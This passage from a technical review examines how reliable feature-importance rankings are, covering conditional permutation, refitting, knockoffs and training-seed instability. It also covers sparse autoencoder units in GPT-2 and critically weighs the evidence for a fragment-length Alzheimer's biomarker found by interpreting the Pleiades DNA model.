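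Attribution maps highlighted the watermark even for networks trained without one, so suppression was not the main cause. Clark and colleagues attribute this to the watermark's visual prominence. The scores also fell substantially when bright pixels had small values instead of large ones, which fits the formula for integrated gradients, since it gives low scores to inputs near their baseline. Tabular data has no edges or bright regions, so the result applies to it only in part, but it weakens many earlier claims that an attribution map had found a shortcut.

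### Conditional permutation

Conditional permutation shuffles a feature only among patients who are similar on the other features. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, explained why this matters by asking when ordinary permutation would leave accuracy unchanged. In general that requires the feature to be independent of the outcome and also of the other inputs, so a positive score can reflect nothing more than a correlation between inputs. Their procedure for a feature $x_j$ has four steps:

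1. Select the columns that are correlated with $x_j$. They used a threshold of 0.2.
2. In each tree, collect the cut-offs for those columns and use them to divide the patients into cells.
3. Shuffle $x_j$ within each cell, using only patients whom the tree did not see in training.
4. Measure the loss of accuracy and average it over the trees.

In a test on twelve simulated features, four of which had correlations of 0.9 with each other, ordinary permutation gave those four importance scores that were far too high. Conditional permutation gave nearly equal scores to features with equally strong effects, but its scores for correlated features with weak or no effects were still somewhat too high.

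Coarse cells are one likely reason. In the twin example, exact conditional permutation of $x_1$ raises the error by $2\times0.0975=0.195$. Permuting $x_1$ within two groups of patients, split at the median of $x_2$, raises it by 0.85, and using four equal groups raises it by 0.45. With coarse cells, the result therefore falls somewhere between marginal and conditional importance, and few readers could tell where.

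Borgonovo and colleagues' method doesn't use cells and works with any model. It converts each column to a normal distribution by rank, predicts $x_j$ from the other columns, shuffles the prediction errors among patients, adds them back to the predictions, and converts the result to the original scale. The new values have the right distribution if the columns follow a Gaussian copula, which means that the rescaled columns are jointly normal. In Hooker and Mentch's ten-feature simulation with a correlation of 0.9, the correct score was 0.033 for each correlated feature and 0.167 for independent ones. The new method came close to the correct scores for a linear model and a neural network, but less reliably for a random forest.

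Real tables often violate the assumption. In the Boston regression, the score for the share of land zoned for large lots fell from 220 to 0.72. A second method from the same researchers, which should agree with the first under the same assumptions, gave 54. The two methods' scores differ by a factor of 75, so their shared guarantee probably doesn't hold for this table.

A lower score after conditioning doesn't prove that impossible inputs had inflated the original. In the twin example, the score falls from 2 to 0.195 even though the model is perfect everywhere. Absurd predictions, such as the house with a predicted price of −1,000, are a better sign of trouble. For the network that had learned $x_1+(x_1-x_2)^2$, exact conditional permutation lowers the score of $x_2$ from 12 to 0, and in that case the whole original score did come from impossible inputs.

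### Leaving one feature out

Leave-one-covariate-out is the formal name for dropping a feature and refitting. The analyst repeats this for every column, using the same training procedure and the same held-out patients. The method creates no artificial patients and needs no model of how the inputs relate. Its main drawback is the amount of training required. A table with 2,185 columns, like the hospital dataset mentioned earlier, needs 2,185 additional models, and the differences between them must be distinguishable from random variation between training runs.

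Hooker and Mentch also recommend shuffling the column before retraining instead of deleting it, which keeps the number of columns constant. They tried this on data about hourly bicycle rentals. Temperature had looked important under ordinary permutation but mattered little after retraining, perhaps because the public dataset also records how warm the weather feels.

For linear models, dropping a feature provably gives half the score of conditional permutation, as in the twin example (0.0975 versus 0.195). Dividing the score from dropping by the part of the feature's variance that the other inputs can't predict, also 0.0975 in this example, gives the feature's squared coefficient, 1. This correction is exact only for linear models, and it becomes very unstable when two features are almost identical.

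The method's most serious weakness is that it gives even an important feature a score of zero if that feature has an exact duplicate. *Exploring the variable importance in random forests under correlations* cites a similar case from prostate cancer, where a model could predict the disease from many different combinations of genes. So a low conditional score is not evidence that a model failed to rediscover a known gene.

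### Scores for groups of features

Scoring correlated features together avoids this problem. The analyst groups the columns by their correlations, without looking at the outcome. For each group, the analyst either drops all the columns and retrains the model, or permutes the columns together. Permuting them together gives each patient the group's full set of values from one other patient, so combinations within the group stay realistic.

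In the table of three models above, the scores for $x_1$ range from 0 to 2, while the score for the pair stays between 1.8 and 2. Dropping both $x_1$ and $x_2$ and retraining raises the error by 1, compared with 0.0975 for dropping $x_1$ alone and 0 for dropping $x_2$ alone. Hooker and Mentch call joint removal the most reliable check they know for such hidden importance, and no combination of single-feature scores can replace it.

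Scoring a group supports a less specific claim, because the score doesn't identify which member matters. Grouping also requires a correlation cut-off. A cut-off of 0.9 pairs the twins, but in a real table a lower one may link most columns into one large group, and a high score for that group is not very informative. Permuting a group can still create rows that describe impossible patients if the group is correlated with columns outside it. Larger groups are more likely to contain a useful column, so a fair comparison with chance uses random groups of the same size.

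### Knockoffs

None of these scores provides a cutoff for selecting features from the ranking. Model-X knockoffs, which Candès and co-workers introduced in 2018, select features while limiting the expected share of false selections. A selection is false if the feature adds no information about the outcome once all the other columns are known.

1. Generate an artificial copy of every column, its knockoff, without using the outcome. Swapping any set of columns with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of the inputs unchanged.
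2. Train one model on the real columns and the knockoffs together.
3. For each feature, subtract the knockoff's importance from the real column's importance. Call the difference $W_j$.
4. Choose an acceptable share of false entries, $q$, and find the smallest $t>0$ for which

$$\frac{1+\#\{j:W_j\le -t\}}{\#\{j:W_j\ge t\}}\le q$$

5. Report the features with $W_j\ge t$.

If a feature adds nothing to the others, it is as likely to score below its knockoff as above it, so $W_j$ is equally likely to be negative or positive. The number of large negative differences therefore estimates how many of the large positive ones are due to chance. With 12 differences above $t$ and one below $-t$, the ratio is $(1+1)/12\approx0.17$, because the method adds one to the negative count. This is below the target of $q=0.2$, so over many repetitions of the study, the share of false entries averages at most 20%.

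This guarantee holds for any sample size and even for a bad model, as long as the procedure treats real columns and knockoffs alike. But it assumes that the analyst knows the joint distribution of the inputs. In practice, analysts estimate this distribution, and errors in the estimate can produce false entries.

Knockoffs also lose power when features are highly correlated. For the pair with a correlation of 0.95, if the procedure treats both features alike, each knockoff must have a correlation of at least 0.90 with its original. A real feature is unlikely to score higher than such a close copy without a lot of data. The 1 in the numerator also means that at $q=0.1$ the method selects either no features or at least ten, so it can't confirm three risk factors in a small table.

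A suppressor can rightly appear on the list because it adds information to the other columns, and so can a leaked billing code. The guarantee covers features that are redundant or look useful only by chance, but not where a feature's information comes from.

### When a feature and its proxy cannot be separated

Suppose a known risk factor and its proxy have a high importance score as a pair, but their individual scores vary among models that predict well. A researcher may then claim that the models rely on information the two share, and that this information predicts the outcome. The evidence doesn't establish that the models rediscovered the risk factor itself.

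Geneticists often face this situation because neighbouring variants on a chromosome tend to be inherited together. *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* argues that high scores for all the correlated variants can even help by pointing to the region that contains the relevant one. Finding the region is a real result, though a smaller one than finding the variant.

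Collecting more patients is sometimes enough to separate the effects of two correlated features. In a linear model, estimating each effect with the same precision takes about ten times as many patients when the correlation is 0.95 as when the features are independent, and about 50 times as many when it is 0.99. Nearly all of the information about the separate effects comes from patients in whom the two features disagree, so it is more efficient to select such patients by their values of $x_1$ and $x_2$, and never by their outcome. Sampling from a population in which the features are less correlated also helps. If the correlation there is 0.5, one patient provides as much information as almost eight from a population where it is 0.95.

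More patients don't help if the important feature is poorly measured. Suppose the laboratory's error in $x_1$ has a variance of 0.1. The recorded value then has a correlation of 0.953 with the true one, hardly higher than $x_2$'s 0.95. The best prediction gives the two columns nearly equal weight, and with enough data, dropping features, conditional permutation and knockoffs would all correctly show that $x_2$ adds information, even though it has no effect on the outcome. Repeated measurements of $x_1$ would show how large the error is and, when averaged, reduce it.

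If the two features always vary together, no analysis of the same kind of data can separate their effects. Strobl and colleagues point out that distinguishing marginal from conditional effects is crucial when investigators can't set the inputs independently. An experiment that changes one feature while holding the other fixed provides the missing cases.

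## How many training runs a ranking needs

A known feature can also reach first place through a lucky training run. With a different seed, the same procedure can produce a model that predicts just as well but ranks the features differently. In boosted trees, the seed matters only if each tree is built from a random subset of the rows or columns. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) trained 50 XGBoost models on all rows and columns, and all 50 rankings were identical. XGBoost uses all rows and columns by default, so an analyst who changes only the seed can end up with 25 copies of one model and mistake their identical rankings for evidence that the ranking is stable. The preprint's short example program contains this mistake.

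### Why equally accurate models disagree

Data underspecify a model when several models fit them about equally well but differ in other ways. The set of near-equal models contains every model $f$ whose loss is within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best:

$$\{f : L(f)\le L_{\min}+\varepsilon\}$$

In the earlier twin example, the correct model ranks $x_1$ above its correlated but irrelevant twin $x_2$. Among linear models that don't, $0.5x_1+0.5x_2$ has the lowest squared error, which is $(1-\rho)/2$ higher than the correct model's, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the twins. The last column below gives the number of test patients at which this difference reaches two standard errors, if the noise in the outcome has variance one.

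| Correlation of the twins | Extra error | Test patients needed to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 70 |
| 0.95 | 0.025 | 650 |
| 0.99 | 0.005 | 3,200 |

When the two features have a correlation of 0.99, accuracy on a test set of 1,000 patients often can't distinguish a model that ranks the real cause first from one that ranks both features equally.

Training usually reaches only a small part of this set, though. Caraker and colleagues ranked the words of a sentence by how much attention DistilBERT, a small language model, paid to them. They fine-tuned the model with five different seeds, and 14.5% of neighbouring word pairs changed order in more than a tenth of the runs. The five models started from the same pretrained weights, which probably kept them close together. When they instead added random noise to the attention weights of ten copies, 88% of pairs did. The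 noisy copies may have predicted worse, so the 88% is weak evidence about near-equal models.

### What agreement between runs can show

Suppose two features are really tied, so each run is equally likely to put either one ahead. All $n$ runs then agree on the order with probability $2\times(1/2)^n$.

Agreement among runs also limits how often further runs could reverse the order. If the true reversal rate is $r$, then $n$ runs show no reversal with probability $(1-r)^n$. The one-sided 95% upper limit on $r$ is $1-0.05^{1/n}$, the largest value for which this probability is at least 5%.

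| Runs, all with the same order | Probability of this if the features are tied | Upper limit on the reversal rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 63% |
| 5 | 6% | 45% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 26% |
| 25 | under 0.001% | 11% |
| 59 | under 0.001% | 5% |

Three training runs that all rank one feature above another are weak evidence that it usually ranks higher. The two features could be tied, or the first could even rank lower in most runs. The same limits apply to any yes-or-no statement about a run, such as "age ranks first".

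The upper limits assume that the analyst chose the expected order before training. If the order comes from the runs themselves, it takes six agreeing runs to exclude a tie at the usual 5% level, because tied features produce five agreeing runs 6% of the time and six agreeing runs 3% of the time.

The calculation is also invalid if researchers report only the runs they like. A feature that ranks first in one run out of five on average has an 89% chance of ranking first at least once in ten runs. Someone who tries ten seeds and publishes the most sensible ranking can therefore present a rare result as a rediscovery.

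### The attribution impossibility

Caraker and colleagues, who are independent researchers, argue in their preprint of May 2026 that no ranking method can fully solve this problem. They set three conditions for a ranking:

- **Faithful:** if a model gives feature A more importance than feature B, the ranking puts A above B.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every training run.
- **Complete:** for any two features, the ranking puts one above the other.

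Suppose one model gives A more importance and another gives B more. A complete ranking must put either A or B first, say A. Because the ranking is stable, it also puts A first for the model that gives B more importance. The ranking isn't faithful to that model, so it can't be complete, stable and faithful at once.

The proof shows that one fixed list cannot match two lists that differ, which is not surprising. It does not depend on correlation, SHAP or the type of model, and the researchers call it deliberately simple. It is harder to determine when training will produce two models whose lists differ.

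The paper's answer relies on symmetry. If swapping A and B leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, then swapping the two columns inside a trained model exchanges their importances without changing the expected error. If the training procedure also treats both columns alike, each feature ranks higher half the time. But this requires the features to have equal effects as well as being correlated. The abstract's claim that ranking any collinear pair "reduces to a coin flip" is therefore too strong for features whose effects differ.

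The preprint also predicts how unequal the two importances will be in one boosted-tree model. In this argument, the feature that gets the first split uses up the signal the two share, and only a fraction $1-\rho^2$ of the other feature's signal remains. Over $T$ trees the split counts are then

$$n_{\text{first}}=\frac{T}{2-\rho^2},\qquad n_{\text{other}}=\frac{(1-\rho^2)\,T}{2-\rho^2}$$

and their ratio is $1/(1-\rho^2)$. The derivation assumes equal correlations within each group of features, independence between groups, and importance scores proportional to split counts.

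The formula fits simulations poorly. At a correlation of 0.9 it predicts a ratio of 5.3, but the measured ratio was about 2.0 for trees with one split, 1.3 for trees three splits deep and 1.9 for trees six splits deep. On real data, the standard deviation of importance per split across models was about 35% of the mean for one-split trees and 66% for trees six splits deep. The researchers describe these formulas as order-of-magnitude predictions. They also checked 305 theorems and lemmas with Lean, a program that verifies that conclusions follow from their assumptions but can't confirm that real boosted trees satisfy those assumptions.

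Two peer-reviewed papers in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* had already reached much of the practical conclusion. D'Amour and colleagues (2022) showed that models with equal held-out accuracy can behave differently in use. Laberge and colleagues (2023) found that a set of models that perform almost equally well supports only a partial order of features, leaving some pairs unranked. Neither finding depends on the assumptions about split counts.

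### How often the order changes

To estimate how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets and looked at pairs of features with an absolute correlation above 0.5. In 52 datasets (68%), at least one such pair appeared in its less common order in more than 10% of runs, meaning at least three of the 20. The preprint's introduction describes this as a change in the most important feature, but the survey didn't measure that, and the unstable pair could be in 30th and 31st place.

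The figure was also higher for larger tables, at 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest, partly because larger tables contain more pairs. In a table with 20 independent pairs, each with a true reversal rate of 5%, there is a 79% chance that at least one reaches three reversals by luck.

The researchers call 68% a conservative lower bound because 20 runs have only a 32% chance of detecting a true reversal rate of 10%. (The preprint also gives this chance as about 60%, which is the result if two reversals count as enough.) This reasoning is right for a single pair, but a dataset counts as unstable if any of its pairs does, which pushes the figure up. The 68% could therefore be too high or too low.

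Correlated features often keep their order. In data on 32,581 loans, the borrower's age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but the models consistently ranked age higher because it was about three times as important. No correlated pair in that dataset was unstable. Reversals are common mainly when two features are both correlated and similar in importance.

*Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (Tsai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that feature rankings were stable overall between training runs. The study used 5,396 matches from five elite European leagues to train models that predict the goal difference from 17 counts, such as shots on target and completed passes. It trained each model with five seeds and compared the SHAP rankings. The mean rank correlation between runs was 0.99 for a random forest, which is not trained by gradient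 descent, and 0.91 for a neural network. With 17 features, a correlation of 0.91 means that a feature typically moves about two places between runs.

Two rankings can have a very high rank correlation and still differ in which feature comes first. Two rankings of 17 features that differ only in the order of the first two have a correlation of 0.998. A claim that a feature ranks first therefore needs a count of how many training runs put it first.

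When Tsai and colleagues explained the same models' predictions on 17 university matches, the network's mean rank correlation fell to 0.23, while the forest's stayed at 0.99. They suggest that university football may lack a settled hierarchy of important actions. A simpler explanation is that none of the models had trained on such matches, which also varied in length and format. Hooker and Mentch found in simulations that networks that agree where they have data can differ widely elsewhere. If that happened here, the drop reflects the networks' behavior and is little evidence about university football.

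### Seeds, patients and sampling in the attribution method

Rankings can change for reasons other than the seed. New training patients lead to a different model, and new test patients change the average importance even if the model stays the same. Some attribution methods also add randomness. KernelSHAP, which approximates SHAP values for any model, fills in unknown features from a random background sample, and permutation importance shuffles values at random.

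Caraker and colleagues compared several of these sources on a dataset of breast tumour measurements, which has 30 features and so 435 pairs. They called a pair unstable if its order changed more than 10% of the time.

| What changed between runs | Unstable pairs |
|---|---|
| KernelSHAP's background sample of 200, same network | 4% |
| KernelSHAP's background sample of 50, same network | 11% |
| XGBoost's seed, same training and test patients | 23% |
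| XGBoost's seed and the split into training and test patients | 37% |
| Neural network, 20 training runs | 87% |

The researchers attribute the drop from 37% to 23% to fixing the test set, but they fixed the training patients at the same time, so either change could explain it. They also note that each seed generally came with a new split, so the 87% may have a similar problem. Still, repeating KernelSHAP on one network produced far fewer reversals than training new networks did, so KernelSHAP's own sampling was a minor cause of the reversals here.

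The 10% threshold is also easier to reach than it sounds. In the experiment with fixed patients, the highest rate was 51%, which is possible only if the researchers counted how often two runs disagreed. By that measure, a pair is unstable if only three of 50 runs disagree with the rest.

In a separate comparison with 50 models per condition, changing only XGBoost's seed made 67 pairs unstable, and changing only the training rows made 45 unstable. Each set of training rows was a random 80% of the same data, so any two sets shared about 80% of their rows. Two groups of entirely new patients would differ more, so the effect of the data is probably larger than this comparison measured.

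The sources differ in how much extra computation can help. Suppose an analyst has $B$ independently collected datasets, trains $M$ models on each and repeats the attribution method $K$ times per model. The variance of a feature's average importance is then

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{data}}}{B}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{BM}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{method}}}{BMK}$$

Most studies have one dataset, so $B=1$. If all three variances equal 1, a single run has a total variance of 3. Training 25 models reduces it to 1.08, and 1,000 models reduce it only to 1.002. More seeds can't reduce the uncertainty from studying only one group of patients.

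Resampling the rows doesn't increase $B$ either, but it does give a rough estimate of the size of the data term. The analyst first sets the test patients aside, then draws random samples of the training patients with replacement and trains a model with a new seed on each sample. Setting the test patients aside first prevents copies of one patient from appearing in both the training and test sets. If a patient has several rows, they should all enter or leave the sample together.

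### Sparse autoencoders trained 96 times

Seeds also affect claims about what researchers find inside a model. A sparse autoencoder may have a unit that matches a known concept, but another autoencoder trained on the same model may lack that unit. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often this happens. They trained 96 sparse autoencoders on one layer of the language model GPT-2, each with 16,384 units, 64 of them active at a time. All 96 saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights.

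Each unit has a direction in the model's activity, which the autoencoder adds to its reconstruction when the unit is active. Gerasimov and colleagues counted a unit as reappearing in another autoencoder if the cosine similarity between its direction and that of some unit there was at least 0.7. Random directions in a space of this size are almost never that similar. On average, a unit reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders. About 52% of units reappeared in at least 95% of them, and about 10% in at most 5%.

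Removing the stable units damaged the reconstruction of GPT-2's activity and its next-word predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable units. Unstable units were active less often, on 0.18% of word positions compared with 0.44% for stable units. A language model mentioned fragments of words in 39% of its descriptions of unstable units, compared with 11% for stable units.

The unstable units rarely reappeared individually, but together they covered much the same part of the model's activity in every run. Similarly, two people can describe every position on the same sheet of paper using different axes, one north and east, the other north-east and south-east. In the autoencoders, the main directions of the unstable units from one seed accounted for the unstable units from other seeds almost as well as for those from the same seed. A classifier trained to recognise unstable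 units in one autoencoder worked nearly as well on the others.

To test this explanation, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane of a 32-dimensional space. Autoencoders with different seeds found the other 80 almost every time. Units for the 20 features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the plane itself recurred. This shows that shared subspaces can produce unstable units, but they may not account for every unstable unit in GPT-2. The shared region in GPT-2 is also fairly large, with an effective dimension around 60% of the whole space, compared with 80% for the stable units.

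With more training, the share of unstable units levelled off at about 8% after ten billion words and word fragments. An older type of autoencoder had less than 1% unstable units but reconstructed the model's activity less accurately.

The most useful test for judging rediscoveries used a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Autoencoders trained on it could still score highly on how well descriptions fitted their units, as Heap and colleagues had found for other models. But few of the units reappeared across seeds, so comparing seeds revealed a failure that the description scores did not show.

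When a unit appears to match a protein binding site, a researcher should therefore report how many autoencoders contain a matching unit. If few do, the information may still be in a shared subspace, and the researcher could test for it with a linear probe. Instability may also explain part of Kendiukhov's finding that two autoencoders matched different transcription factors. However, all 96 autoencoders were fitted to the same trained GPT-2. Testing whether gradient training regularly finds a concept also requires training the underlying model more than once.

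### Reporting intervals, ties and top places

A ranking can describe one model or the training procedure that produced the model. A hospital that uses one fixed model needs that model's ranking, which doesn't change unless someone retrains the model. A claim that gradient training finds age without prompting is about the procedure, so it needs several runs.

The following table shows a compact way to report them, with invented figures for 25 runs and four features.

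| Feature | Mean importance | Ranked first | In the top two | 95% interval for the top-two share | Place by mean importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.48 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 87–100% | 1 |
| Glucose | 0.29 | 0 | 15 of 25 | 41–77% | 2–3 |
| Delirium | 0.27 | 0 | 9 of 25 | 20–55% | 2–3 |
| Urea | 0.20 | 0 | 1 of 25 | 1–20% | 4 |

The top-two column shows a top-$k$ frequency, the share of runs in which a feature ranks in the top $k$. The intervals use Wilson's formula, which still gives sensible results when a count is close to 0 or 25. The analyst should choose $k$ before looking at the results, because some cut-off will usually favour the expected feature.

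The last column comes from comparing pairs of features within the same run. Suppose glucose exceeds delirium by 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.06 across 25 runs. The standard error of the mean difference is $0.06/\sqrt{25}=0.012$, and the 95% interval runs from about −0.005 to 0.045. Because this interval includes zero, the table lists the two features as tied for second and third place.

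A feature's best possible rank is one plus the number of features clearly above it, and its worst is the total number of features minus the number clearly below it. To have 95% confidence that all these ranges are correct at once, the analyst needs wider intervals for the pairwise differences than the usual 95% ones. With 20 features, for example, there are 190 pairs, and at the 5% level about ten would look different by chance even if every feature were tied.

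A tie in such a table means that the analyst could not determine the order from these runs. The features may still differ in importance, and more runs may separate them. Averaging alone never produces a tie. If two features matter equally, either one is as likely as the other to have the higher average, whether the analyst averages five runs or 5,000. The analyst therefore needs a rule for declaring ties.

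Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP values over 25 or more runs and treating two features as tied if

$$Z=\frac{|\text{mean difference}|}{\text{standard deviation}/\sqrt{M}}<1.96$$

Here $M$ is the number of runs. This test compares the average importances of two features, and with enough runs it will separate almost any pair. It doesn't show that a single run would give the same order. In the breast tumour data, the largest perimeter and the largest area of the cell nuclei had a correlation of 0.98 and mean importances of 0.940 and 0.901, a difference of only about 0.15 standard deviations. If the differences are normally distributed, 200 runs would typically give a $Z$ of 2.1, but any one run would still have a 44% chance of reversing the order. A report should therefore give the reversal rate next to the average.

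The same calculation gives the number of runs needed. If the mean difference is $\Delta$ and its standard deviation is $\sigma$, the averages come out in the wrong order at most 5% of the time when

$$M\ge 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

A difference of half a standard deviation requires 11 runs, and the difference between perimeter and area requires about 120. The preprint reports no reversals for this pair after averaging 50 runs, but by its formula, independent averages of 50 runs would still be in the wrong order about 14% of the time. The researchers had trained only 50 models. If they drew their averages from those models without repeats, every average used the same 50 models, so no reversal could appear.

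They suggest estimating $\Delta$ and $\sigma$ from five trial runs, which gives only a rough idea. After five runs, the true standard deviation could plausibly be almost three times the estimate, and the required number of runs would then be about eight times the number calculated. It is safer to add runs in batches up to a maximum chosen in advance, and to report every run. Stopping as soon as the expected feature moves ahead would bias the result towards that feature.

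If all the runs used the same training patients, the intervals in the table reflect only variation from the seed. To support a claim about patients in general, the 25 runs should also use resampled training rows, and the report should state what changed between runs.

### Leaked features that rank first every time

No number of runs can rule out leakage. In the earlier drug example, training picks up the leaked billing code first from every starting point. Resampling the patients doesn't help, because the code is just as informative in every sample. The undetected virus in the cancer data would pass such a test too, because most samples of one cancer had the same artificial value. If a leaked feature ranks first in 25 of 25 runs, the 87–100% interval is correct, but the feature is still useless for a real prediction.

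Leaked features may even rank more consistently than real ones. Real risk factors are often correlated with other features of similar importance, so their order can change between runs. A column that records the outcome usually ranks well ahead of every other feature. Removing a leak may therefore make the runs agree less, and an analyst who chooses between two versions of a table by how well the runs agree could keep the version with the leak.

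## Tests on new data and by experiment

A leaked feature can rank first in every training run, so exposing it usually requires data collected differently. An independent cohort is a group of people whose data were not used to build the model, usually from another study or hospital. A feature that fitted the first group by chance will normally fail in the new group, and so will a shortcut that existed only at the first site.

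A shortcut that exists at both sites will still pass the test. Suppose a memory clinic separates the plasma from its patients' blood within an hour, while the tubes from healthy volunteers sit until the evening. The delay lowers some measurement by one standard deviation, and the disease doesn't affect that measurement. The measurement then separates patients from volunteers with an AUROC of 0.76, and it will do so again in any cohort with the same routine. The AUROC falls to 0.50 if all the tubes sit equally long, and to 0.24 if the patients' tubes are delayed instead. An independent cohort is therefore much more informative if its staff collected and processed the samples differently.

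### DNA fragment length in Alzheimer's disease

In January 2026, Goodfire and the neuroscience company Prima Mente reported that a model detected Alzheimer's disease mainly from the lengths of cell-free DNA fragments, which dying cells release into the blood. Inside a cell, DNA winds around protein spools called nucleosomes, which shield it from cutting enzymes. A typical fragment is therefore about 167 bases long, enough to wrap around one spool, plus a short linker. Earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation, a chemical mark on DNA that differs between cell types, but not to fragment length.

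Prima Mente's model, Pleiades, has 7 billion parameters and learned from 1.9 trillion tokens, each standing for a DNA base or a methyl mark. The company trained a classifier on the model's internal activity, using blood from 81 people in an Oxford University study. About half had a diagnosis of Alzheimer's, and the patients and controls were similar in age and sex. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how the researchers got from this classifier to a much simpler one:

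1. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layer of Pleiades and used gradients to score each unit's contribution to the diagnosis. Nine units accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.
2. They chose seven measures of fragment length, such as the median and the share of unusually short fragments, and calculated each one in 354 regions of the genome. This gave 2,478 candidate features.
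3. Within each person, they replaced the values of each measure with their ranks across the regions, to reduce differences between batches of samples.
4. They resampled the 81 people 100 times, selected features each time, and kept the 11 features that came up in at least 90 of the resamples.
5. They fitted a logistic regression to these 11 features and tested it on 25 people from another cohort, OPTIMA.

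They also built classifiers from methylation and from estimates of which cell types the fragments came from, using the same selection procedure.

| Features | AUROC on the 25 people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell type of origin | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| Fragment length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67–0.99 |
| Fragment length and cell type | 0.83 | 0.65–0.96 |
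| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

### How much 25 people can show

The new cohort was essential because choosing 11 features out of 2,478 can select noise, as in the earlier example with 5,000 random columns. Resampling gives little protection because every resample comes from the same 81 people. The interval for fragment length excludes 0.5, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, although the researchers tested six sets of features on the same 25 people.

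The estimate is very rough. If 12 of the 25 people had Alzheimer's, moving one of those patients from the lowest score to the highest would change the AUROC by 0.08. Narrowing the interval to 0.05 on either side would take about 330 people, half of them with Alzheimer's.

Goodfire's claim that fragment length generalises better than methylation has weaker support. The two intervals overlap between 0.56 and 0.79, but this doesn't settle the question, because both classifiers scored the same people. The comparison depends on the standard error of the difference:

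$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{diff}}^2=\mathrm{SE}_1^2+\mathrm{SE}_2^2-2r\,\mathrm{SE}_1\mathrm{SE}_2$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between the two AUROCs over repeated samples of people. The published intervals imply standard errors of about 0.10 and 0.13. If $r=0$, the difference of 0.23 has a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.55. If $r=0.5$, the interval barely excludes zero. Goodfire could estimate the interval directly by resampling the 25 people and calculating the difference each time. Methylation may also be a weak baseline, since *MethConvTransformer* (2026) notes that researchers have struggled to replicate blood methylation findings across cohorts.

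People also made more of the choices than the headline suggests. Before training the classifier, Prima Mente kept only fragments from regions where methylation differs between cell types relevant to Alzheimer's. Goodfire later found that the informative regions lie near genes plausibly related to the disease, but many of the other candidate regions may too. A fair comparison would use random sets of regions drawn from the same 354 candidates. The seven measures of fragment length also came partly from cancer research that had already linked short fragments to disease.

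The nine units that track fragment length are the least prompted part of the finding. But any network that reads a fragment from one end to the other has easy access to its length, so an untrained copy of Pleiades might also contain such units. In training, the classifier had to learn that length helps predict the diagnosis, which is harder than tracking length.

### Blood handling and fragment length

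The researchers concede that they can't use interpretability to determine whether the features behind a prediction reflect biology or "artifacts of data collection". Fragment length is open to such artifacts. *Evaluation of pre-analytical factors affecting plasma DNA analysis* compared seven kits for extracting cell-free DNA and found that fragment size varied significantly between them. In 219 clinical samples, fragments were also shorter in plasma processed immediately than in archived plasma. According to *Emerging frontiers of cell-free DNA fragmentomics*, blood cells release their own DNA into the plasma if blood is left for more than six hours in a common type of tube.

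Two other results are more reassuring. The comparison of kits also tested three ways of collecting blood from 23 healthy volunteers and found no significant difference in fragment size. In *Combining variant detection and fragment length analysis improves detection of minimal residual*, nine lung cancer patients had blood drawn into two kinds of tube at the same time, and their fragment-length scores did not depend on the tube. However, *Evaluation of automatic cell free DNA extraction metrics using different blood collection* summarises 27 studies of sample handling and calls their conclusions "somewhat contradictory", since few used the same methods.

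The kind of fragment may matter more than the average length. In *Long-read sequencing identifies aberrant fragmentation patterns linked to elevated cell-free DNA levels*, Berman, Erdman and colleagues (2026) sequenced fragments of all lengths from cancer patients and healthy people. They traced fragments of 1,000 to 4,000 bases to delays in processing the blood, and fragments above 7,500 bases to cells that burst during processing. But they concluded that the excess of fragments shorter than 145 bases in some cancers was real. This is evidence against a simple handling artefact in Goodfire's classifier, which relies heavily on short fragments. However, Berman and colleagues also found extra DNA from blood cells as well as tumours in these patients, and suspect inflammation or another whole-body response. If the same is true in Alzheimer's, short fragments could be a proxy for inflammation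 that has other causes.

Ranking the regions within each person gives some protection against the effects of poor sample handling. If handling made every fragment in a sample ten bases longer, the order of the regions by median length would stay the same. But the ranks would change if handling affected some regions more than others. DNA from burst white blood cells could have this effect, because nucleosomes sit in different places in different cell types.

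The test cohort differed from the first mainly in age, in how doctors had made the diagnosis, and in any effects of sample collection and sequencing. Those differences make the result of 0.78 more convincing. But OPTIMA is the name of a long-running Oxford study of memory and ageing, so both cohorts probably come from the same city and may have shared some routines. The researchers also tried their classifier on people with and without Parkinson's disease, and it had an AUROC of 0.51 (0.41 to 0.62). This makes it less likely that the classifier detects a general difference between patients' and volunteers' blood samples, provided the Parkinson's study had the same difference in handling.

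Researchers could test the effect of handling without recruiting patients. They could divide one person's blood among several tubes, process the tubes after one hour, six hours and a day, and calculate the classifier's score for each. If the scores differ by as much as those of patients and controls do, handling could explain the result.

As of early October 2026, no independent group appears to have replicated the finding. Goodfire says that validation in larger cohorts is under way, and the biotechnology magazine GEN reports that Prima Mente is using Pleiades in a clinical study at 15 sites in the UK. *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* describes the training data as proprietary, which makes the model hard for outsiders to rebuild. The 11 features are much easier to check, because another group could calculate them from its own blood samples.

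Goodfire's *Life Sciences* page calls the result the "first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model. That claim is far too strong for a test on 25 people. Goodfire adds "if validated" on another page about the same work, which fits the evidence better. The result is a good reason to run a larger study.

### Changing the input and changing the world

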